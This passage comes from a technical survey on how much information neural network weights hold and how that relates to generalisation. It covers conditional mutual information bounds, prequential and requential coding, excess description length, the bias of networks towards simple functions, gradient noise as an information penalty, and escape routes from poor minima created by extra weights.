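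Livni's result doesn't establish that the weights must record many examples, because storing a single example with a million coordinates can take a million bits. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, therefore used conditional mutual information, in which each example counts for at most one bit. They proved that any algorithm that comes within ε of the best test loss must, for some source, have conditional mutual information of order 1/ε². The best algorithms need about that many examples, so the information per example does not shrink, and the bound stays at a constant however accurate the algorithm is. They also constructed an adversary that looks at the weights and recognises a constant fraction of the training examples, while almost never mistaking a new example for one of them.

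Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, reply that the trouble lies in measuring the weights as they are. Their method changes the weights before measuring:

1. Choose a random projection, independently of the data, that turns the d weights into a much shorter list of numbers.
2. Add noise to the list, so that it holds only a limited amount of information.
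3. Map the noisy list back to d weights, and check that the resulting model has nearly the same gap as the original on average.
4. Apply the bound to the short list and add the difference in gaps.

For the problems of Livni and of Attias and colleagues, projecting onto a single number is enough. The gap is then at most 8LR/√n for any algorithm, any source and any number of weights, where R is the radius of the ball and L is the largest rate at which the loss can change with the weights. In the example with 100 lists of signs, the squared distance counts as having L = 2, because only its linear part affects the gap. The bound is therefore 1.6 instead of 490. This is 80 times the true gap, but it is below the maximum loss of 4 and shrinks as the number of examples grows.

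Sefidgaran and colleagues also conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation. They replace each learned model with a compressed one that has nearly the same generalisation gap, and prove that an adversary can't recognise a substantial share of the compressed model's training examples without often mistaking new examples for training examples. This does not contradict the theorem of Attias and colleagues, which requires the weights to stay within a ball, because the compressed weights can leave it. The compressed model nearly preserves the gap, but in general a model with the same gap could have a higher test error.

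The lower bounds matter less for real networks than for theory. They apply when the number of weights, d, is extremely large compared with the number of training examples, n. According to Sefidgaran and colleagues, one version of the proof by Attias and colleagues requires d of order n² log n, which for 50,000 examples is about 27 billion weights, ignoring constants. The lower bounds also hold for the worst-case source of data, and natural images may be very different from it. But they do rule out a general theorem that every good learner must hold little information in its weights.

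### A sufficient condition, not a cause

A short description guarantees a small gap between training and test error, but a network with a long description can also have a small gap. The guarantee implies that a network that memorises its training labels without generalising very likely has a long description. For example, if a network gets 50,000 training labels in ten classes right but is wrong on 90% of new images, then with probability at least 95% its description takes at least 166,000 bits under any code fixed in advance, which is about the length of the list of labels.

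The small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on true labels had zero training error and about 14% test error. The formula would account for this if the network had a description of about 11,000 bits, which is less than a hundredth of a bit per weight. The compressed VGG-16, which classifies the same kind of images, takes about 270 times as many bits. Either far shorter descriptions of such networks exist or something other than description length keeps their test error low, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

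A tight bound would not explain why a network's test error is low either. Cutting the unused digits from the threshold classifier shortens its description by 800,000 bits and improves its guarantee from 2.4 to 0.012, but barely changes its predictions. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their argument about language models, which gives evidence that a model's complexity is low but "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". That explanation has to come from the training process and the data, since the theorem takes the trained network as given.

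## Measuring learned information from the training run

Encoding a network's weights directly requires choosing a precision for each one, and nobody knows which digits matter in a large network. Another approach is to count, over the training run, the bits of data that the training algorithm needed to reach those weights. The training algorithm then serves as the code, so it has to be fixed before anyone sees the data.

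### Sending the labels without the weights

Suppose again that the sender and the receiver both have the training images and only the sender has the labels. They agree in advance on the architecture, the initial weights, the training procedure and a seed for the random numbers. The prequential code, whose name joins "predictive" and "sequential", then works as follows:

1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels, giving every class the same probability.
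2. Both train a network on that block. They use the same initial weights and random numbers, so they obtain the same network.
3. The sender encodes the next block of labels with this network's predicted probabilities, and the receiver decodes it with the same probabilities.
4. Both train again on all the labels sent so far, use the new network for the next block, and continue until no labels are left.

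After the last block, the receiver trains once more on the full set and obtains the sender's final network. The sender never transmits any weights, because the labels and the agreed procedure determine them, so the number of weights does not add to the message's length.

The table works through an example with 50,000 labels in ten classes. The losses are invented but plausible.

| Labels sent | Labels trained on so far | Loss per label (bits) | Bits sent |
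|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0 | 3.32 | 3,300 |
| 1,001 to 5,000 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 10,000 |
| 5,001 to 20,000 | 5,000 | 1.5 | 22,500 |
| 20,001 to 50,000 | 20,000 | 0.8 | 24,000 |
| Total | | | 59,800 |

Every loss in the table comes from labels that the network had not yet trained on, so the message is short only if the network generalises at each size of training set. Memorising old labels doesn't help to encode new ones. Blier and Ollivier prove, by counting short descriptions, that no code can do noticeably better than guessing on random labels. With more than 99.9999% probability, a random list of labels has no description that saves more than 21 bits, even one that uses the images.

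"The Description Length of Deep Learning Models" (2018) reports experiments in which the prequential code compressed labels far better than the variational code, which sends noisy weights. The table gives the shortest message found with each code.

| Code | Handwritten digits: bits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10: bits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 199,000 | 10% | 166,000 | 10% |
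| Variational | 22,200 | 98.2% | 89,000 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 93.3% |

The best prequential code for the digits used an eight-layer convolutional network and took 0.07 bits per label. The sender may also have to specify the training recipe, but picking one of a thousand recipes takes only 10 bits.

The size of the difference was unexpected, because in models that meet the BIC's conditions, the two-part code, the exact Bayesian code and the prequential code all have nearly the same length for large n. Neural networks don't meet those conditions, and Blier and Ollivier left open why the variational code is so much longer than the prequential code. Besides the limits of independent noise, one possible cause is that the optimisation stops short of the best noise distribution. Another is that even the exact posterior would give a longer message than the prequential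 code. They doubted that the prior was the cause, since Gaussian priors of various widths gave similar results.

The prequential code is also longer than it could be, because a large network predicts badly when it has seen few examples. On CIFAR-10, the best network needed about 1,000 images before it encoded new labels in fewer bits than guessing would, and 5,000 before the total message was shorter than with guessing. Switching between models during the message shortens the code. For example, the sender can use a network that stopped training early for the first blocks and one that trained for longer for the later blocks.

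### Subtracting the labels

The prequential message delivers both the labels and a network, so its length does not measure the network alone. A common way to separate them is to subtract the bits needed to encode the labels given the final network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the result as the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) justifies the subtraction on the grounds that the shortest description of a model and its data together is about as long as the shortest description of the model plus that of the data given the model. It also calls the estimate crude. The prequential message need not be the shortest description of the pair, and no part of it contains the network by itself.

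Two measures of learned information start from the prequential code length, which is the total loss on the training examples when the network predicts each one before training on it. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang and colleagues subtract the final network's total training loss and call the result the prequential regret. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) instead subtract the final network's average test loss times the number of training examples, and call the result the excess description length.

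Suppose that the final network in the example has a training loss of 0.05 bits per label and a test loss of 0.5. The regret is 59,800 − 2,500 = 57,300 bits, and the excess description length is 59,800 − 25,000 = 34,800 bits. Since both start from the same message, they differ only in what they subtract:

regret = excess description length + n × (test loss − training loss)

The last term is n times the generalisation gap in loss. Here it is 50,000 × 0.45 = 22,500 bits. Regret counts everything that lowered the training loss, including memorised labels, while excess description length counts only what also helps on new examples.

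### What regret says about the weights

Yang and colleagues wanted to replace the informal subtraction with a theorem. Under this theorem, the expected regret is at least as large as the information that the weights hold about the labels, given the images, provided that the final network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as an ideal observer would. This observer knows the images, the final weights and how training works, and works out which lists of labels could have led to those weights. According to Yang and colleagues, the condition holds when the network fits its labels almost perfectly and many lists of labels lead to the same weights, but fails when the network fits badly or memorises strongly.

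For any given weights, the network's probabilities for all possible lists of labels add up to 1, and so do the observer's. The network can therefore match or beat the observer on every list only if their probabilities are identical.

A weaker version of the result follows from the terms that Achille and Soatto used to split the training loss. On average, the final network's training loss is the uncertainty about the labels that remains for the ideal observer, plus the extra bits that the network takes because its predictions are not ideal. The prequential message is as long, on average, as the uncertainty about the labels given the images, plus the extra bits that the intermediate networks take because they don't know the true source. Subtracting one from the other gives

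expected regret = information in the weights about the labels + extra bits of the intermediate networks − extra bits of the final network

The last term is at most the final training loss. So the information can exceed the expected regret by at most that loss, which is close to zero when the network fits its labels almost perfectly. This holds even without the theorem's condition.

However, the information in this formula can be very small. If each image determines its label, as is nearly true in CIFAR-10, someone who knows the source has no uncertainty about the labels for the weights to reduce. Almost all the regret is then the second term, the bits used because the intermediate networks hadn't yet learned the rule. With random labels, the information can be as large as the whole list of labels. Regret is therefore better understood as the amount of labelled data, in bits, needed to train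 the network than as the length of a description of its weights.

Yang and colleagues also derive a guarantee about test error from the regret, but it doesn't rule out any error rate. The description-length bound needs a code that doesn't depend on the training set, but the prequential code can be decoded only with the training images. They therefore pool the training and test images, split the pool at random, and add the bits needed to describe the split. With 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, the split takes 39,000 bits to describe.

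This addition makes the guarantee useless, because the limit on test error is then always 100%, even for a network with no regret. Suppose a network is wrong about exactly 10,000 images in the pool. The probability that a random split puts all of them in the test set is 1 in 2^39,000. The guarantee can exclude this worst case only if the network's description gets a share of the risk larger than that probability. But the description includes the split, so its share is at most half the total risk divided by 2^39,000, which is too small.

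### A correlation that is partly built in

The case for regret thus rests on experiments. Yang and colleagues trained 540 residual networks with 56, 83 or 110 layers on CIFAR-10, varying the weight decay, the batch size, the random seed and the choice of 15,000 training images. They divided each training set into at most 40 steadily larger blocks and continued training the same network from one block to the next. The table gives the Pearson correlation of several measures with the generalisation gap, across the networks that classified more than 85% of their training images correctly.

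| Measure | Gap in loss | Gap in classification error |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Direct estimate of the information in the weights | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Weight information plus the information in a layer's outputs | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The figures for the other measures come from earlier work with the same settings. The direct estimate fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights of networks trained on different subsets, which is a rough approximation in so many dimensions. Its low correlation may be due to a poor estimate rather than a weak relation between information and the gap. Regret also has a smaller advantage if only the ranking of the networks matters. Its rank correlation with the gap in loss was 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the average information that the layers' outputs hold about the images.

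On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues trained 99 networks with 18 to 152 layers and again found correlations above 0.9. Three networks had negative regret, which can't be a description length. These were small networks with very strong weight decay that classified fewer than 25% of their training images correctly.

Part of these correlations follows from arithmetic. The measure they compared with the gap, regret per example, equals the excess description length per example plus the gap in loss, so they were partly correlating the gap with itself. If the excess description length per example were the same for every network, the correlation would be exactly 1, whatever caused the networks to overfit. If it were uncorrelated with the gap and had a standard deviation 43% as large, the correlation would be 0.92, the value they found. The gap in classification error isn't part of the formula, but it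 usually rises and falls with the gap in loss.

Regret can still be useful as a prediction despite this overlap, because computing it takes no test set. Each block of training labels serves as a small test set before the network trains on it. But this makes regret close to ordinary validation, in which a trainer holds back some examples to estimate the test error, and a validation error doesn't explain why a network generalises. Comparing regret with the loss on the last block alone would show whether adding up the losses over the whole run improves the prediction, but Yang and colleagues don't include this comparison.

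### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

Donoway and colleagues designed excess description length to distinguish two ways that further training on a small dataset (fine-tuning) can make a language model good at a task. The training may give the model a new ability, or it may only bring out one that the model already had. The difference matters for safety because someone with little data and computing power could unlock a latent ability. Test scores before and after training don't distinguish the two cases, since models with and without the latent ability can start with the same score.

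Excess description length measures how many bits of the training labels went into better predictions on new examples. For random labels, it should be about zero if the network keeps giving all K classes similar probabilities, because training labels and new labels then both take about log K bits each to encode. A network that memorises random labels usually becomes confidently wrong about new images, which can make its excess description length negative. For example, if a network took 3.5 bits to encode each of 10,000 random labels from ten classes and had a final test loss of 6 bits, its excess description length would be 35,000 − 60,000 = −25,000 bits. With a training loss of zero, its regret would be 35,000 bits, slightly more than the 33,200 bits in the labels.

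Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected value can't be negative if no training step raises the expected test loss. Training far past the best stopping point or using too high a learning rate breaks this condition. They interpret a negative value as a sign that training has damaged the model's ability to generalise.

Even one example can supply a lot of information. Suppose that a learner considers 1,000 rules equally likely, and that all but one of them predict "no" for a certain input. If the correct answer is "yes", the label takes 10 bits to encode, and it settles which rule is right. This may be how a few examples can bring out an ability that a pretrained model already has, as they only have to identify it. (The formal statement in the paper limits the contribution of a yes-or-no label to 1 bit. That is true of the average label, but an unexpected one takes more.)

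Teaching takes more examples. Donoway and colleagues model it as collecting separate facts, each of which the learner has to see once. If the data contains 100 equally common facts, and knowing a fact saves 5 bits each time it comes up, their formula gives the following values.

| Training examples | Excess description length (bits) | Per example |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 0.90 |
| 179 | 267 | 1.49 |
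| 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 |

The value per example rises until the learner has seen most of the facts, then falls as further examples repeat them. For a latent ability, it should fall from the start. Donoway and colleagues report this difference in experiments with Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a small model trained on simple stories. They also trained small adapters, which did worse than full fine-tuning above a certain number of bits per adjustable weight. The threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits when the model already had the ability and more than 1 bit when it did not. Training a model on a related skill beforehand moved a task from the second group to the first.

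These patterns can be misleading if the model also has to learn how to format its answers. Formatting is easy to learn, so it produces a burst of information at the start that looks like a latent ability. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the tokens that hold the answer.

Regret and excess description length depend on the training procedure as well as the final network. If the learning rate is ten times lower, the early losses fall more slowly and the prequential message gets longer, even if the network ends up with the same predictions. The extra bits come from slower learning, and the final weights need not hold more information.

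### Paying only for what the model didn't know

The prequential code becomes very wasteful for language models. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the model still gives heads a probability of 50%, encoding each toss takes 1 bit. On average, 0.47 bits of this come from the coin's randomness and 0.53 from the model's wrong probability. Once the model has learned the coin's bias, each toss still takes 0.47 bits, although the model learns nothing more from it. Text also contains a lot that no model could predict. At 4 bits per token, encoding 2 billion tokens takes 8 billion bits, while storing a model with 100 million weights in 32-bit format takes only 3.2 billion.

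Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid this cost by not sending the real text. Another random sample from the same source would usually train an equally good model, so the receiver doesn't need a particular sample. Their method involves two models. The sender trains one, called the teacher, on real text. The sender and the receiver each train an identical copy of the other, called the student, on text that the student itself generates:

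1. The sender and the receiver agree on the student's initial weights, its training procedure and a seed for the random numbers.
2. They use the student and the shared random numbers to define a numbered list of candidate batches of text. Both can produce any batch on the list from its number.
3. The sender compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the candidates, and picks one by a rule that makes the chosen batch look like a random sample from the teacher.
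4. The sender transmits the number of the chosen batch, and the receiver generates that batch.
5. Both train the student on it and go back to step 2 with the improved student, while the teacher continues to train on real text.

The receiver ends up with the trained student without having the teacher or the real text. The number in step 4 takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits. If the teacher gives some batch 1,000 times the probability that the student does, the student needs about 1,000 tries to produce one like it, and a number up to 1,000 takes 10 bits. Averaging the base-2 logarithm of this probability ratio over the teacher's samples gives the KL divergence in bits. In the coin example, where the teacher assigns the biased coin's true probabilities and the student assigns 50% to each side, the divergence is 0.53 bits per toss. When the teacher and student assign the same probabilities,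 it is zero, and the sender can always take the first candidate. Havasi and colleagues used the same method to send weights.

The expected message length for each batch is at most the KL divergence plus 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits. For a batch of half a million tokens with a divergence of 0.05 bits per token, the KL term is about 26,000 bits and the rest is about 35. Decoding would be practical, since it takes about as much computation as ordinary training, but finding the right candidate to send would mean generating about 2^26,000 of them, so nobody can send a model this way in large batches. Qiu and colleagues only calculate the message length, which is enough because a description-length bound requires only that the code exist. They sample the student's training text directly from the teacher, which gives the same result on average, and add up the KL divergences. This takes about 2.3 times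 as much computation as ordinary training.

The message is shortest if the teacher stays only a little ahead of the student. Each step of the prequential code adds bits for the whole distance between the model and the true source. Here each step adds bits only for the distance between the student and the teacher, which start out identical. Qiu and colleagues shortened the message further by averaging the teacher's recent weights, which removes random movements that the student would otherwise have to copy. They also periodically replaced the teacher with a copy of the student and trained it on real text until its loss matched the old teacher's. The new teacher usually resembles the student more than the old one did.

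### How many bits the models took

Qiu and colleagues trained models with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens each of web text split into characters, web text split into ordinary tokens, and small greyscale images as pixel sequences. Their code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code. Its complete messages were shorter than the 400 million bits that the weights would take at 4 bits each, and much shorter for the characters and images. The prequential messages were longer than the weights in 32-bit format. Subtracting the final model's loss on the data reduced the prequential length, but it was still well above that of the new code.

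Since the code doesn't count randomness in the data, it can also measure how much there is to learn from a dataset. Qiu and colleagues trained on 5 billion tokens of several kinds. Random strings and repeating strings gave very short messages, images gave longer ones, and text gave the longest. The prequential code gave similar totals for random strings, images and text, because it also counts their randomness.

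Qiu and colleagues trained models with 1.7 million to 247 million weights on the characters and the images, and models with up to a billion weights on ordinary tokens. They then compared how many bits each model had taken by the time it reached the smallest model's final loss. Larger models took fewer bits, so information can fall as the number of weights rises. The largest took far less than 1 bit per weight. Larger models need less help from the teacher to reach the same loss because they learn more from each token.

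Averaging the predictions of several models had a similar effect. Qiu and colleagues trained groups of one, two, four and eight models, each with 77 million weights, on the same generated text, so that one message described the whole group. Larger groups needed shorter messages to match the final loss of a single model, even though they had up to eight times as many weights.

This is good evidence that a model with more weights can have a shorter description at the same loss, but computation accounts for part of the difference. The receiver has to train the model to decode the message, and training a larger model takes more computation, which the description length doesn't include. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a small model could also have a shorter description if the sender and receiver used a larger model to encode its training text. The experiments therefore compare descriptions found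 with a particular procedure, and they don't establish that the larger model's function is simpler in itself.

### Bounds computed from the code

Qiu and colleagues used these message lengths in Finzi and colleagues' bound on a language model's test loss. With weights rounded to 4 bits, the description-length terms had been the same for models of all sizes. With the new code, the number of bits per weight fell as the models grew and was close to 1 for models trained on 20 tokens per weight.

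At 4 bits per weight, the description length is 0.139 nats per token, and with the usual 50,257-token vocabulary the two largest terms of the bound are 1.50 and 0.53 nats. At 1 bit per weight, they are 0.38 and 0.26 nats. For the character model with 247 million weights, the full bound on the gap between training and test loss was 0.26 nats per character.

The bound also tightened as the models grew while the data stayed at 2 billion tokens. On the character data, the guaranteed test loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models went from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Bounds based on 4 bits per weight got worse, because the description grew with the number of weights while the amount of data stayed the same. Qiu and colleagues assumed that rounding the weights did no harm, which favoured the 4-bit bounds.

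At 20 tokens per weight, bits per weight fell as a power law across the five largest models. If that trend continued indefinitely, the guaranteed gap would shrink to zero, but five points can't establish that it would, and the smallest models didn't follow it. These models also had fewer weights than training tokens, so the results are less informative about image classifiers with dozens of weights per training example. Like the bound of Finzi and colleagues, this bound covers new tokens that follow contexts from the training text.

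In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but after about one pass through the data the description length terms in the bound rose faster than the loss fell, so the bound on test loss was lowest at that point. They describe this as predicting gradual overfitting. The prediction is weak because the bound is only an upper limit, and the real test loss can keep falling while the bound rises. But the length of a code for rounded weights couldn't have predicted overfitting at all, since it stays the same however often the model has seen the data.

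The code describes only the student. The student's loss stays close to the teacher's, but the guarantee does not cover the teacher or any model already trained in the usual way. Applying the method to such a model requires training a student to imitate it, and the student may be slightly worse. Rounding the weights, by contrast, works on any finished model without another training run.

The message also includes information that the student learned and later forgot, because its length can only grow during training. Qiu and colleagues consider removing this information an open problem. Until someone solves it, the message length is an upper limit on the information in the final student, and that limit may be loosest for the longest training runs.

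## Why training finds networks that hold little information

A short description guarantees a small gap between training and test error, but the theorem does not explain why training would produce a network that has one. There are 10^10,000 ways to label CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. A network that can memorise random labels could probably fit the training images perfectly and still label the test images in almost any of these ways, nearly all of which are no more accurate than guessing. Yet gradient descent tends to find one of the few accurate labellings. To explain this, researchers have suggested that simple functions may take up more of weight space than complex ones, that the randomness in training may act as a penalty on information, and that extra weights may give training more ways to move away from poor solutions.

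### Simple functions take up more of weight space

Choosing a network's weights at random also makes the function it computes random. Let P(f) be the fraction of random weight settings that give the function f. This fraction is far larger for some functions than for others.

Algorithmic information theory limits which functions can come up often. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the random weights can work out P(f) for every function, and can build a code in which f takes −log₂ P(f) bits. The architecture, the weight distribution and this codeword together describe f, and no description is shorter than K(f). Therefore

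K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + constant

The constant depends only on the architecture and the weight distribution, so it is the same for every f. Rearranging the formula shows that P(f) is at most a constant times 2^(−K(f)), so any complex function must be rare. A simple function can also be rare, because K(f) can be much smaller than −log₂ P(f).

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured how the probability P(f) that random weights produce a function f depends on the complexity of f. They used functions that take seven bits and return yes or no. Such a function is a list of 128 answers, one for each possible input, so there are 2^128 of them, or about 3 × 10^38. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so they estimated it with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which gives repetitive lists a low value. They drew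 100 million random weight settings for a network with ten layers of 40 units. P(f) fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the estimated complexity.

This rate matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows as about 2^K, so a function picked uniformly at random is almost certainly complex. If the network gives each function a probability of 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and the network is about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one. Mingard and colleagues found that the probability was nearly flat across levels of complexity.

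They could also weaken this bias by increasing the standard deviation σ_w of the random weights in their network, which used tanh units, whose output varies smoothly between −1 and 1. At σ_w = 8 instead of 1, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that random weights nearly always gave one of them. Even a small weakening can have this effect. If P(f) falls as 2^(−0.8K), a single function with K = 100 is about a trillion times less probable than one with K = 50, but there are 2^50 times as many functions with K = 100, so together they are about 1,000 times as probable as those with K = 50.

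Mingard and colleagues trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training answers exactly, and one chosen uniformly at random predicts the other 64 no better than chance. On simple targets, the network with σ_w = 8 made significantly more errors than the one with σ_w = 1, although both had the same number of weights and fitted every training example. The σ_w = 8 network typically learned functions more complex than the target. On very complex targets, both networks did poorly.

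Mingard and colleagues also compared this bias with the usual way of controlling complexity, by setting an upper limit on complexity and discarding every learned function above it. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the networks usually could not fit the training data. Test error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Raising the limit further increased the error of the uniform random choice in proportion, as the classical trade-off predicts. The error of the network with σ_w = 1 hardly changed, because the network rarely learned a complex function even when the limit allowed it.

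The experiments also suggest that training behaves roughly like drawing random weights until they fit the training set, a procedure called guess-and-check. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this by the probability that random weights produce a function of each complexity level. The result closely matched how often gradient descent ended at a function of each level, for several targets and training-set sizes.

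If training does behave like guess-and-check, the information in the trained weights depends only on P(D), the fraction of random weight settings that fit the training set. Guess-and-check draws from the prior restricted to those settings, so the KL divergence from the prior is −log P(D). If one setting in a million fits 64 yes-or-no training answers, the weights take about 20 bits (13.8 nats) to describe, compared with 64 bits for a list of the answers. Leaving out small terms, a PAC-Bayes bound then limits the average test error to 13.8/64, or 22%. The fractions for all 2^64 possible lists of answers add up to 1, so fitting a random list takes at least 64 bits on average. The same network would hold little information after training on a simple target and a lot after training on random labels.

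De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved a related result for very wide networks that sort strings of n bits into two classes. On average, the nearest string in the other class is one bit away for a classifier chosen uniformly from all possible ones, and at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bits away for a random network, which is about 5 for strings of 1,000 bits. If someone flips bits in random order, the uniformly chosen classifier changes its answer after two flips on average, and the random network after about n/3. The proof treats the network's outputs as a Gaussian process, which is exact only for infinite width, but simulations of networks with two hidden layers agreed with the result.

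The bias also appears in language models. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, generated sequences of ten binary tokens with untrained and trained versions of GPT-2. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of its repeating pattern, so 0, 0, 0, … has complexity 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1, … has complexity 2. The untrained models produced low-complexity sequences exponentially more often than high-complexity ones, and the trained models favored low complexity even more strongly.

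### Guess-and-check compared with gradient descent

The evidence for realistic networks is less direct, because Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the predicted distribution of learned functions for systems of this size. They trained fully connected networks on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and again found that a larger σ_w gave more test errors. On the digits, the difference between σ_w = 1 and 2 shrank when they replaced some labels with false ones. They also distinguish why large networks generalise at all from why some generalise better than others. They expect the features that gradient descent learns to be important for the second question, which can't be answered using random weights.

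If volume in weight space were the whole explanation, guess-and-check, which samples random weights until they fit the training data, should generalise as well as gradient descent. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) found that the two methods had comparable test accuracy, but only on small training sets, because random weights almost never fit a large one. Peleg and Hein later pointed to confounding factors in those experiments. In their own experiments, guess-and-check did worse than gradient descent, and widening the network helped only gradient descent.

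*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that volume is not always enough to explain why networks generalise. The paper studied matrix factorisation, which learns a matrix as a product of weight matrices, with or without nonlinear units between them. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. For example, if a two-by-two matrix of rank one has the first row (1, 2) and a second row that starts with 3, the second row is three times the first, so the missing entry must be 6.

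Guess-and-check fails on this problem when the layers are very wide. Each entry of the product is then a sum of many random terms, and the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so knowing three doesn't help predict the fourth. Alexander and colleagues proved that, as width grows, guess-and-check becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the training data. The theorem covers linear, tanh and other antisymmetric units. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent generalises well on problems of this kind.

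They also proved that depth has the opposite effect. With linear units and weights scaled so that their product has a fixed size, the error of guess-and-check goes to zero as the number of layers grows. In their experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth.

These results limit the volume explanation without contradicting the experiments on bit strings. In matrix factorisation, the columns of the matrix act like unrelated inputs. But different bit strings usually share many bits, and random networks tend to give similar strings the same answer. The bias towards simple functions therefore depends on the architecture and the type of input, and gradient descent can add a further bias.

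### Gradient noise as a penalty on information

Ordinary training computes each step from a small random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. The method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles for deep networks*, proved that under certain conditions this noise acts as an information penalty. After long training, the distribution ρ of the weights minimises

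average of Φ over ρ − (η/2B) × entropy of ρ

Here η is the learning rate, B is the batch size, and Φ is a function of the weights that takes the place of the loss. The KL divergence from a uniform prior is a constant minus the entropy, so this is the loss-plus-information objective with a penalty of η/2B per nat. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles the penalty. This is consistent with what Lau and colleagues found, that higher learning rates and smaller batches gave lower estimates of the learning coefficient.

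The proof assumes that steps are small enough to treat training as continuous, that the distribution of the weights eventually stops changing, and that any motion that does not lower the objective runs in closed loops. The prior is uniform over a bounded region of weight space, so it treats useful and idle weights alike. In the earlier example with 1,010 weights, an information penalty under that kind of prior shrank the useful weights along with the idle ones.

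A more serious limitation is that Φ equals the training loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Chaudhari and Soatto measured the noise in small networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found it in only 0.3% to 2% of the directions. SGD therefore combines its penalty on information with a function other than the training loss. The theorem doesn't guarantee that low values of that function go with low test error.

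The theory also implies that the penalty disappears when each step uses the whole training set, because the steps then contain no sampling noise. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks trained this way can still generalise in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*. They trained a ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at every step, adding changes to the training procedure one at a time. Every run in the table used randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images.

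| Training method | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128, 117,000 steps | 95.70 |
| Whole training set, 300 steps | 75.42 |
| Whole training set, 3,000 steps and a gentler learning rate schedule | 87.36 |
| As above, with a cap on the length of each gradient | 93.85 |
| As above, with a gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 95.68 |

For each fixed block of 32 images, the gradient penalty adds the squared length of the block's gradient to the loss. Earlier theoretical work had shown that SGD implicitly adds nearly the same term, so Geiping and colleagues removed the randomness but restored part of its effect explicitly. The network reached 93.85% even without the penalty, so most of the original 20-point gap came from poor optimisation. A fully deterministic version, trained on ten fixed variants of every image, reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same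 images.

Other training methods give a similar result. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports training an image network with eleven gradient-based methods and two that don't use gradients. All thirteen networks generalised far better than a linear model. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that this is mostly due to the architecture, because functions that generalise take up more volume in its parameter space, and that SGD sometimes improves generalisation slightly. Gradient noise may well lower the information in the weights further, but none of these experiments measured that effect.

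### Extra weights and ways out of poor minima

Small networks can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change in the weights raises the loss although much better weights exist elsewhere. In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) argue that adding hidden units turns many of these minima into points from which gradient descent can keep lowering the loss. They call the new downhill directions escape dimensions, and base the argument on theorems that Fukumizu and Amari proved in 2000.

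Suppose a network is stuck at a local minimum and one of its hidden units contributes 2σ(wx) to the output, where x is the input, w is the incoming weight and σ is a smooth function. Replacing the unit with two copies whose outgoing weights add up to 2 leaves the network's function unchanged. The gradient also stays at zero, but the incoming weights of the copies can now move separately. For a small change e,

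σ((w + e)x) + σ((w − e)x) ≈ 2σ(wx) + e²x²σ″(wx)

4σ((w + e)x) − 2σ((w + 2e)x) ≈ 2σ(wx) − 2e²x²σ″(wx)

The first line uses copies with outgoing weights 1 and 1, and the second uses 4 and −2. The changes in output have opposite signs, so one of them lowers the loss unless the network's errors are uncorrelated with x²σ″(wx). Some ways of splitting the unit can leave the network at a local minimum, but in realistic cases at least some other splits nearly always let the loss decrease.

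Martinelli and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three hidden units trained to imitate one with four. Its squared error got stuck at about 10⁻⁴. They then trained it again from the same starting weights, but with one unit split into two copies. The error stalled near the same value, then fell as the copies moved apart, and the network learned the weights of the four-unit network.

They offer this as a replacement for the lottery-ticket explanation, in which a larger network is more likely to contain a small subnetwork whose initial weights happen to train well. To test that explanation, they took four-unit networks that had learned their target, restored their initial weights, added one randomly initialised unit, and trained them again. Only about 65% of the enlarged networks succeeded, so containing a good subnetwork does not guarantee that training succeeds.

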